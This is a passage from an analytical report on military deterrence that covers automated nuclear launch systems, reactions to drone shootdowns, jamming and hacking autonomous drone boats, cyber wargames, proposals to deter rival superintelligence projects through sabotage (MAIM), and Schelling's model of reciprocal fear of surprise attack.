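### Getting the rival to believe it

In the story, intelligence agencies removed the doubt a real government would have about whether the launch system was automated. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz concede that outsiders would find such a system extremely hard to verify. No state would share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control over launch decisions, and a state that expected to gain from automation would have a reason to lie about having it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's problem therefore returns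 in another form, because the rival may accept that the machine would fire but doubt that any leader would turn it on.

A state could try to overcome this doubt by demonstrating the system, or by announcing it publicly so that a lie would damage its leader's reputation. A rival would also be more likely to believe the claim if it came from a government that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Schwartz and Horowitz think a threat can work even if the rival doesn't fully believe it. That is plausible, but doubt should weaken the threat. If the effect shrank in proportion, a rival that saw an even chance that the system was real would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about six points instead of 12.3.

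Pauly and McDermott question how far leaders can manipulate chance at all. They argue that events rarely take the decision away from leaders, although theories of brinkmanship usually assume that they do. Two aircraft may collide, or a nuclear weapon may even go off by mistake, but a leader must still decide whether to respond with a nuclear launch. In their view, threats work in such crises because nobody can be sure how a frightened or humiliated person will choose. They make an exception for a doomsday machine that already exists, the case Schwartz and Horowitz examined.

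Leaders can make accidents more likely, for example by putting forces on alert or letting pilots fly close to enemy aircraft, but they are much worse at controlling how the other side interprets these actions. In October 1969, President Nixon wanted North Vietnam and the Soviet Union to think he was unpredictable enough to use nuclear weapons. He sent 18 B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, where they turned and circled. He also instructed Henry Kissinger to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control.

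One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two aircraft flew so close together that a later classified report called the operation unsafe. Nixon gained nothing from taking these risks. The North Vietnamese saw him as a calculating man putting on an act, and one of their senior diplomats later explained that American troops were already leaving, so Nixon had less and less force to threaten them with.

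An automated force would have an advantage over Nixon's approach because it would not depend on a leader's acting ability. It could still fail in the same way if the rival thought its owner was bluffing, and drone boats that can start a war by accident would be just as dangerous in that case.

### A machine meant only to retaliate

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want automation for a different purpose. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave American leaders too little time to respond, and that a first strike might cripple the command system before anyone could order retaliation. They suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". War on the Rocks published their follow-up, *America Needs a Dead Hand More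 than Ever*, in March 2024.

The Estonian experiments are little help in judging this proposal, because Putin's imaginary machine protects a conquest, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's would answer a nuclear attack on the United States. Even sceptics of nuclear coercion find that kind of threat believable, so automating it would add less credibility. Automation would mainly get the order out when leaders were dead or cut off, as the Soviet Perimeter system was supposed to do. That would give an enemy less reason to try to escape retaliation by killing the leadership.

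With an automated threat, a false warning could start the war. Johnson adds that an enemy could feed the system corrupted data or trick its sensors, and he concludes that the risks rule out any likely bargaining benefit. He admits that his argument is mostly deductive because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, still insisted in 2021 that a human must control targeting and use. Schwartz and Horowitz would rather strengthen the forces that can survive a first strike, which would reduce the need for automation.

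The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Draft legislation before the US Senate would forbid the system that Lowther and McGiffin want.

### Yielding measured without preemption

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether Britain should cross Putin's line, and whether it should help Estonia by other military means. They did not ask whether NATO should destroy the automated launch system, jam its sensors or break into its network. An MP who opposed air strikes in Estonia might have welcomed a cyberattack on the launch computer, or might have thought it the most reckless option, and the nine-point figure would include both kinds of MP.

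The experiments therefore compare yielding with holding on, and leave out the rival's third option, striking. As in the reef example, a threat can discourage a rival from holding on without making it prefer yielding to striking.

In the Estonian scenario, few people would expect a strike to succeed, because disabling one launch system would leave most of Russia's large nuclear arsenal intact. Respondents who ruled out an attack without being asked were probably right. Drone boats around a reef are much easier to attack, so the leverage that Schwartz and Horowitz found may apply least to the forces a rival could most easily remove.

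Fear of accidents would make the difference larger. Suppose automating the boats added 13 percentage points, about the increase the British public perceived, to the chance of disaster *after* the rival gave up the reef. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss from yielding would rise from 10 to 23. The rival would then prefer striking to yielding at a 79 per cent chance of success, down from 92 per cent.

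People sometimes take such an option when they have it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many of the players who knew of a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system exploited it during a crisis.

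## Physical strikes on forces that carry no crew

In the reef example, the rival lost 2 by attacking the drone boats, a fifth of what it would lose by giving up the reef. A figure that low is believable only if the boats' owner reacts mildly to the attack. Some evidence suggests that it would, because destroying a drone kills nobody on board.

### How states react to losing a drone

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) offers two reasons for the difference: a state that has lost only a machine sees less need to weaken the enemy's forces before the next flight, and its leaders are less angry.

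To test this, he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played American planners supporting a fictional ally, Dakastan, against its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had just brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

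All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that had lost a drone did. The players' remarks fit this result. On a team that had lost people, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." On a team that had lost a drone, one player joked about sending Katunia a bill, and his team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft made no difference, a split this complete between the teams would occur by chance about once in 35 tries, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

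The drone teams still wanted to respond because they feared that ignoring the loss would invite another. One team planned to send fighters with later drone flights and threatened to use force if Katunia fired again.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot was rescued or captured. The officers therefore seem to treat a crewed aircraft as a different kind of target, whether or not anyone dies.

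On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone over or near the Strait of Hormuz. According to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace, President Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radar and missile batteries, then cancelled them. Trump said he did so ten minutes before the attack, after a general estimated that it would kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate for an unmanned drone. He said a person on board would have made "a big, big difference." An Iranian commander claimed that his forces could also have shot down an American P-8 aircraft carrying 35 people but chose not to. The United States added sanctions and, as Lin-Greenberg notes, launched a cyberattack, a much milder response than the cancelled strikes would have been.

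Other cases fit the pattern better. Leys contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

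If shooting down drones brings little retaliation, people will do it more often. Players behaved this way in a separate wargame reported by Lin-Greenberg. The publisher's summary of his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), describes the overall effect as more frequent conflict that is less likely to escalate. That is reassuring when people decide how to respond to each clash, but less so near forces that can escalate by themselves, because every minor clash gives them another chance to react.

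### Why a whole force may cost more to attack

Lin-Greenberg's experiments concerned the loss of one aircraft at a time, and the drone was unarmed and remotely piloted. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", which implies that losing something less disposable would matter more. Another thought that the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify a strike or a special forces raid. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses seriously reduce what a military can do, which he expects to happen sooner in states with small fleets.

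A state that loses all its boats at the reef in one night has probably lost the dispute as well, so it has a reason to retaliate even if nobody has died. Suppose the expected retaliation raised the rival's penalty for attacking from 2 to 7. The rival would then need a 97 per cent chance of success, rather than 92, to prefer attacking to giving up the reef. If the penalty rose above 10, even an attack certain to succeed would be worse than yielding.

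In 2026 the United States retaliated after losing a drone. Iran shot down an American MQ-1, and on 30 and 31 May American fighters destroyed Iranian air defences, a ground control station and two attack drones, according to *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. Iran then fired missiles at American troops in Kuwait, but US forces shot the missiles down, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites, then downs missiles Tehran fired at troops* (2026). Within days, a clash that began with the loss of an uncrewed aircraft had put soldiers at risk. But the two countries had been at war since February and were under a shaky ceasefire, and CENTCOM also cited threats to shipping, so the loss of the drone may have prompted the strikes without being their main cause.

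Forces without crews still have people around them. The 150 people whose deaths Trump weighed in 2019 were Iranians on the ground, and an attack on a drone base would likewise kill technicians and guards. Iran has attacked such bases. ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026) reports that the United States had lost more than a dozen Reapers in the war by mid-March 2026, including some hit on the ground.

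Some states deliberately put people in danger to make an attack riskier for the attacker. Schelling observed that a small American garrison in an allied country could not stop an invasion, but that its soldiers' deaths would force the United States to respond. Leys points out that robot sentries on the border between the two Koreas could not serve this purpose, and that South Korea might trust the American commitment less if robots replaced the American troops. By the same reasoning, a state that feared an attack on its drone boats could put sailors on a few of them.

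Lin-Greenberg's experiments do not cover drones tied to nuclear weapons, which are a harder case. A state that lost the underwater drones guarding its missile submarines might conclude that an attack on the submarines had begun. Its response would then depend far more on what it expected to lose next than on the price of the drones.

The players who showed restraint in the wargames also had half an hour to debate. If a flotilla can return fire without orders, its owner may have no chance to decide that losing a few boats does not justify a war. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is still an open question.

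### Whether a strike can reach everything

Large drones are fairly easy to destroy. The United States lost at least 45 Reapers in the war with Iran, about a quarter of its fleet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Reapers fly slowly and often low. Some crashed because the link to their operators failed, a weakness that an autonomous aircraft might not share. Even so, about three-quarters of the fleet survived more than five months of fighting, which would be a poor result for a rival that needed to eliminate the whole threat at once.

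The Pentagon wants to replace the Reaper with cheaper armed drones that attack in swarms, which would give an enemy many more targets. The best time to attack a swarm is before it launches. In the reef example, the rival had a 36 per cent chance of destroying all 20 boats when they were separate. If the boats were still aboard two transport ships, and the rival had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each ship, its chance of destroying all the boats would rise to 90 per cent. In 2016 American fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a coordinated group. Before the release, an enemy would have needed to stop only the jets.

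Drones have no crew, but the jets and transport ships that carry them do. The rival's best chance of destroying all the drones may therefore be to attack these carriers, which are also the targets most likely to provoke retaliation. Attacking the drones after launch will probably kill fewer people, but it is much less likely to destroy them all.

A force might also depend on computers far from the fighting. Altmann and Sauer expect a swarm's decision-making software to run on the drones themselves or, if they can communicate, higher up in the military network. In the second case, a rival could bomb the data centre running the software. However, software is easy to copy, so the attack might fail if a backup were running elsewhere. It would also not stop drones that already carried the software they needed.

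Destroying a control station makes sense against drones that need operators, but with autonomous boats it could make matters worse, because it might remove the owner's only means of calling them back. Jamming the boats' radio links carries a similar risk.

How much the rival gains from a partial success depends on what it fears. If it fears that 20 boats could sink a convoy, destroying ten of them helps a great deal. If it fears that any one boat could kill sailors and start a war, most of the danger remains, and the attack may trigger a response from the surviving boats. Swarms are also built to keep working after losses. The military analyst Paul Scharre, whom Leys quotes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, expects a swarm to lose its fighting power gradually, whereas a force that relies on one expensive aircraft can lose all its fighting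 power at once.

Leys wants to use this resilience to prevent accidental wars. Under his proposed rule, a swarm could not fire in anticipation of an attack unless human life was in danger. In his example, drones patrolling a disputed border detect a missile radar and calculate that they are about to lose 5 to 10 per cent of their number. They may take evasive action but may not fire until the missile has exploded. This would prevent some false alarms from turning into battles and give people more time to intervene.

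Leys' rule could also make an attack more tempting. In the reef example, a 10 per cent chance that the boats would fire first was enough to make the rival yield. The rule would remove that chance, and the rival would attack. A state that adopted the rule would therefore need enough boats, or boats spread far enough apart, that no single strike could destroy them all.

### When the drones threaten a rival's nuclear forces

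A rival may attack uncrewed boats because they might escalate a crisis by accident. It has a further reason to attack if the boats' owner could use them deliberately to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons.

Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms could attack missiles, bombers and command systems. The smallest drones could carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that may be enough to damage an antenna, a sensor or an air intake. Autonomous craft might also put missile submarines at risk. They think such weapons would give states a strong incentive to attack first, because the weapons are cheap, endanger none of the attacker's soldiers and are hard to defend against in large numbers. They accept that an attacker might have little confidence in disarming its enemy this way, but the possibility would still make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

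Giving up a reef would not remove the threat from the drones, because they would still be there afterwards. This lasting threat would therefore make an attack more attractive, just as a lasting risk of accidental escalation does. Since the threat exists in peacetime too, it could motivate a preventive attack long before any crisis.

Ukraine demonstrated part of the danger on 1 June 2025, when its security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones near Russian bases for long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. The SBU had smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about ten.

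Operators flew the drones remotely, and the SBU said that software guided some of them along a planned route when they lost their signal. The raid is therefore better evidence of what small hidden drones can do to parked bombers than of what happens when machines choose the targets.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers shows that an attack on nuclear forces doesn't have to lead to nuclear war. Russia's published doctrine allows for nuclear use if an attack on critical sites would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded with conventional weapons. It still had its land-based missiles and submarines, and Ukraine was attacking aircraft that had been bombing it for years. If the United States and Russia were in a crisis but not yet at war, the loss of ten bombers to hidden drones could look like the start of a larger attack.

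The raid also shows how hard it would be to preempt such a force, since Russia did not find the trucks in time. A government that feared a similar raid might instead strike depots, factories and command posts, which would kill more people. It could also reduce the danger without attacking anyone by building shelters for its bombers or spreading them among more airfields.

When both sides have swarms close together, the decision to strike first may fall to their control software. Altmann and Sauer imagine software that mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and has a fraction of a second to evade or fire back before it loses its drones. Leys imagines a South China Sea war that begins in a similar way, when an American autonomous aircraft attacks a Chinese radar it has classified as hostile. Altmann and Sauer do not expect this kind of escalation if only one side has such weapons,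 though that side's rival would still have the other reasons to attack.

### Whether fear of escalation makes an attack lawful

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence can begin before the enemy attacks. Leys follows those who allow it under the Caroline test. That test, set out in an American letter of 1842, requires the need to act to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

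A general fear that drone boats might escalate would almost certainly fail this test. A government weighing a 1 per cent weekly risk against the loss of a reef has time to deliberate, and it could withdraw. The case for striking would be much stronger if a boat had turned towards a ship and was about to fire. Some real incidents fall between these two situations. In February 2026 an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was flying towards an aircraft carrier with what an official called "unclear intent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian drone flying ‘aggressively’ shot down by US F-35 in Arabian Sea* (2026).

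The state that fires first must also prove that its strike was justified. Leys notes that the International Court of Justice applies a strict and objective standard, so a sincere but mistaken belief that an attack had begun would probably not excuse the strike.

An armed attack gives its victim a right to self-defence, but it is unsettled whether an attack by a machine without a direct human order counts as one. In a 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice distinguished between sending armed groups into another country and supplying weapons to them, and it has been reluctant to treat damage from naval mines as an armed attack. Leys thinks a strict reading could leave the victim of an autonomous weapon with no right to use force in reply, though he expects scepticism and suggests that a court might look at the amount of damage instead. Oddly, under the strict reading, the less control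 a state had over its boats, the more easily it could argue that it had not attacked anyone, and the weaker its rival's legal case for destroying them early would be.

The law on the owner's response is also uncertain. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property can count as an armed attack. Leys argues that endangering people may be a disproportionate response to an attack that threatens only a machine. Trump gave a similar reason for cancelling the strikes on Iran in 2019.

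## Disabling autonomous forces without destroying them

A rival that fears the response to sinking the drone boats could try to disable them instead. It might jam the radio links between the boats and their commanders, feed the boats' sensors false information, or break into the network that runs them.

### Why a disabling attack looks safer

A rival might disable autonomous forces rather than destroy them mainly because the victim may not retaliate much. At the reef, a rival that expected retaliation for destroying the whole flotilla needed a 97 per cent chance of success to justify attacking. If it lost only 1 from a disabling attack, instead of 7, it would need a 91 per cent chance.

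Some evidence supports this hope. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider reviews statistical studies, wargames and surveys, which suggest that crises involving cyber operations are no more violent than others, and that the operations sometimes calm them. One possible reason is that people react less emotionally to a cyberattack than to more visible kinds of force.

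A disabling attack is less deniable, reversible and bloodless than it looks. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) expect that a victim would have little trouble identifying the attacker, because a crisis leaves so few suspects. Jamming ends when the jammer is turned off, but that does not undo anything the boats did while jammed, which could include sinking a ship and killing people aboard.

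### Access that disappears on discovery

A network intrusion usually works only while the victim doesn't know about it. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Gartzke and Lindsay note that within weeks of its discovery, defenders had patched the software flaws it used. They also report that undisclosed flaws sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars and are worth almost nothing once public.

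The problem is older than computer hacking. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents about an American programme called CANOPY WING. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. According to Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove*, the Soviets learned of the programme from a spy in NATO and changed their communications protocols.

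A rival has more reason to attack early if it could lose its access to the boats' network. Suppose its way in gives it a 95 per cent chance of success with a loss of 1, so its expected loss from attacking now is 6. As before, each week of delay carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster. If the access were permanent, waiting a week would make sense only if the owner had at least a 16 per cent chance of backing down within the week. If there is also a 20 per cent chance each week that the owner finds and closes the way in, after which the rival would have to give up the reef at a loss of 10, the owner's chance of backing down must be at least 26 per cent for waiting to make sense.

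### Why secret access makes bargaining harder

States can often avoid a war if they agree on who would do better in it. In Gartzke and Lindsay's account, nuclear weapons help them agree because a state can show off its missiles without making them much easier to stop. Soviet leaders, for example, paraded theirs through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés. A state with secret access to an enemy's network cannot safely show it off, because giving enough detail to be believed would let the enemy fix the fault that the access depends on. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

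Suppose the rival at the reef had broken into the boats' network and could stop them from firing. It would then see no reason to yield. The boats' owner, unaware of the intrusion, would see no reason to yield either, and might push the crisis further than it otherwise would. The intrusion would make the rival safer from the boats but also make a war over the reef more likely.

Discovery does not necessarily calm things down. Gartzke and Lindsay work through what could happen in a nuclear crisis:

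- If the victim finds the intrusion but cannot fix it in time, it may accept a worse bargain, or it may use its weapons before it loses them.
- If the victim finds the intrusion and fixes it, the old balance of power returns, but the victim now has evidence of hostile intent.
- If the victim wrongly believes that someone has broken in, it may react in either of these ways to an attack that never happened.

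They consider a crisis between a strong state and a weak one the most dangerous, because the strong state is likely to break into the weak one's systems undetected.

An attacker can sometimes overcome the commitment problem by revealing access that the victim cannot remove within days, such as a device hidden deep in the victim's hardware, and threatening to use it. But any concession the attacker wins may last only as long as the access does.

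A victim that detects an intruder also has to guess the intruder's purpose, because spies mapping a network use many of the same methods as attackers trying to shut it down. Even a victim that is sure it is under attack cannot tell whether the attacker will stop at disabling its systems. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have planned to disable Soviet command systems without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, since a blinded enemy would eventually recover. An owner that suddenly lost contact with its boats might likewise expect missiles next.

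### A wargame with 580 players

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same wargame with 115 teams between 2018 and 2020 to find out what people would do with such access. The 580 players included military officers, officials, nuclear and cyber specialists, business people and students. About 71 per cent were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

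Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, sends in security forces and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action. The game took about three hours.

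The researchers randomly gave each team a cyber exploit, a cyber vulnerability, both, or neither. An exploit was a secret way to cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. A vulnerability meant that Other State had the same kind of access to the team's own nuclear command system. The briefing described the exploit as very likely to work, but said that nobody knew how long the access or its effects would last.

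| Team had | Used cyberattack on nuclear command, scenario 1 | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used cyberattack on nuclear command, scenario 2 | Nuclear attack, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | about half as often | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | not given | 28% | just over 30% (with row below) | 0% |
| Neither | not given | 28% | just over 30% (with row above) | 0% |

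No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams with only an exploit did so, as did 11 per cent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. The group sizes in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* imply that these were very few teams, about five of 24 and three of 26, so the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. All eight nuclear attacks came from teams with an exploit, and the probability of that would be less than 1 in 200 if the exploit had no effect.

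Among players on teams with only a cyber vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that it made them more cautious about nuclear use. Many theorists had expected a state afraid of losing control of its nuclear weapons to hurry to use them, but no team's written plan gave fear of a cyber vulnerability as a reason for a nuclear attack. Some vulnerable teams did respond by handing launch authority to lower commanders or machines, which has its own dangers.

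Schneider and colleagues think overconfidence explains the behaviour of the teams with an exploit. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, but players tended to trust the exploit more than they worried about the vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway. Players most often said they used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack, and many thought it less escalatory than other options.

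Some teams used the cyberattack only as a first step. In the second scenario, 43 plans explicitly discussed attacking Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes, and only four left it out. If Other State had detected one of those 39 cyberattacks and assumed that other attacks would follow, it would have been right about half the time.

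The game gives weaker support to the idea that fragile access compels early use. More than half of the teams with only an exploit did not use it in the first scenario, and many said they were saving it. The prospect of losing the access did not outweigh their wish to keep a mild crisis from escalating.

The percentages probably don't apply directly to a real crisis. The researchers deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one is likely to be. The players had no live opponent, so the vulnerable teams read about a weakness but never saw their own systems stop working. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a government would react to an attack already under way. The game also had no drone boats, but a rival with secret access to a flotilla would be in much the same position as the teams with an exploit, and it might overestimate its chance of success, *s*, in the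 same way.

### What the boats do when the link is cut

An attacker that cuts an autonomous force off from its commanders needs to know what the force will do next. Some forces stand down, while others continue with their last orders, as the submersible did in Leys' scenario. A fail-deadly force responds to the loss of contact by attacking.

The Soviet Perimeter system was a version of this last kind with more safeguards. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership, and if there was none, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. An enemy that only cut the link would not have triggered a launch, because the system also required an explosion and a person still had to decide,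 two safeguards that a drone boat might lack.

Suppose the rival can jam the reef flotilla with a 98 per cent chance of cutting off every boat, at a cost of 1. If it is sure that the boats will stand down, *s* is 0.98 and its expected loss is only 3. If it is less sure, it has to multiply 0.98 by the probability that they will stand down:

| Probability that the boats stand down | Chance of success, *s* | Expected loss from jamming | Best choice, if yielding costs 10 |
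|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 3 | Jam |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 7.9 | Jam |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 12.8 | Yield |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 52 | Yield |

The rival must be about 93 per cent sure that the boats will stand down before jamming beats yielding. A better jammer barely helps, since even a perfect one would lower that threshold only to 91 per cent. If the boats are fail-deadly, a better jammer makes things worse, because it releases more of them.

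That level of confidence may be hard to reach. As with an automated launch system, outsiders cannot easily verify what the owner says. The owner may also be wrong about its own boats. If each of 20 boats independently had a 1 per cent chance of carrying the wrong setting, the chance that all of them would stand down would be only 82 per cent.

The rival could try to break into the network and read the boats' instructions to find out whether they would stand down if jammed. With a 90 per cent chance that they would, the rival's best choice without further information is to yield and lose 10. If it knew the answer, it would jam boats that stand down and yield to boats that don't, which would reduce its expected loss to 3.7. It therefore has a strong reason to break in, preferably long before any crisis. If the owner catches it, though, the break-in will look like preparation for an attack.

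Boats that continue with their last orders when jammed will not escalate, but they will not stop either. Jamming, like bombing their control station, may also prevent their owner from calling them home. A rival that jams such boats and then decides to give up the reef may therefore have made yielding more dangerous.

Deception might avoid some of this, because boats that accepted a false order to go home would never register a lost link. But *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* identifies attacks on trust in data as carrying the greatest risk of escalation, because operators who discover one false message may stop believing the true ones. The boats' owner might then ignore a genuine offer to end the crisis.

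Schneider argues that a centralised network with few pathways makes an attacker more confident and therefore more tempted to attack deliberately, while a complex, spread-out network raises the risk of accidents. If every boat took orders from one control centre, the rival might think that a single intrusion could stop them all. The rival would need several ways in, and would be less sure of success, if the boats used several kinds of software and several links. This variety would discourage a disabling attack without the danger of a fail-deadly design, in which an ordinary radio fault could start a war.

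### Sabotage of AI projects under development

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can use the threat of disabling attacks to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any of its projects that threatened their survival, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

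*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes sabotaging a rival's AI project as preemptive. In this report's terms it is preventive, because the project is still under development. The rival at the reef faces weapons already in the water, in a crisis that could get out of control that week. Cutting power to an unfinished AI project would not normally make it attack anyone, whereas doing so to a fail-deadly flotilla could, and the saboteur's difficulty is instead making the damage last.

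That difficulty is one of the main objections in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether. Developers can return to a saved copy of a damaged model, and they can switch off hardware before an attack spreads. MIRI says even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay may not deter a state that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate the world.

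Rivals must also know when to act. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as a possible red line, but MIRI replies that progress towards it is gradual and hard to observe from abroad, and that the last stage might move too fast for anyone to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a project that posed no such threat.

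Better computer security could make the arrangement more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would rest on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses it.

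Others would rather reduce the reasons to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it could withstand a rival's advance without having to stop it.

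## How fear of attack feeds on itself

In the reef example, only the rival had to decide whether to attack, while the owner of the drone boats launched them and waited. A real owner would also watch for an attack and might want to use its boats before losing them. The rival would know that, which would give it another reason to attack first.

Schelling compared this problem to meeting a burglar. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. The burglar wants to leave, and the householder wants him gone. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot. Either may then fire in self-defence, even though neither has any other reason to shoot.

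In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling found that two sides' fears of attack can build on each other even if both sides reason correctly, but only under certain conditions. The paper, written for the American research institute RAND, became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

### How likely an attack must seem

Suppose that a state would lose 60 if it struck first, 100 if it were struck, and nothing if peace held. If the state puts the chance of being struck at p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so it should strike first once p is above 0.6.

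Now add an autonomous force that has an independent 10 per cent chance of escalating out of control, also at a cost of 100. Waiting turns out well only if the rival holds back and the force does too, so the expected loss is

100 × [1 − 0.9(1 − p)].

This reaches 60 when p is about 0.56. Ten points of extra risk lower the threshold by only about four points, because in some of those cases the rival would have attacked anyway. The threshold falls to 0.5 with a 20 per cent chance of uncontrolled escalation and to zero with a 60 per cent chance, so at 60 per cent the state gains nothing by waiting even if it is sure that its rival will not attack.

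This reasoning assumes that a strike removes the danger from the autonomous force. If the same 10 per cent chance remains after the strike, the threshold returns to 0.6, because the state runs that risk whether or not it strikes. An uncontrollable force that a strike cannot reach therefore makes a crisis more dangerous but does not increase the incentive to strike first.

### Why the fears may not grow

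The arithmetic takes p as given, but each state's estimate of p depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the other is making the same calculation. To analyze this circular problem, Schelling assumed that each side had a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a taste for war that the other side had overlooked. He also assumed that both sides knew both chances. He then asked whether these chances would lead to a larger chance of attack.

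His payoffs to a state were as follows:

| | Other side waits | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **State attacks** | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best result for both states, so neither has a reason to attack if it trusts the other completely. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking even if it decides to wait. If both decide to wait, each has an expected payoff of 0.64. Attacking a waiting opponent has an expected payoff of only 0.4, so both wait, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20 per cent. Each knows that the other's fears are not strong enough to make it attack, so neither has reason to fear more than that original 20 per cent risk.

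If the original chance is 80 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Both sides switch from waiting to attacking when that chance rises above 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. In this example the threshold is 0.5. Fear adds nothing to the original chances below the threshold but makes war certain above it.

One unreliable side is enough to start a war. Suppose one state has an 80 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and the other a 20 per cent chance. The more reliable state attacks in self-defence. The unreliable state would have preferred to wait, but it expects this attack, so it attacks as well.

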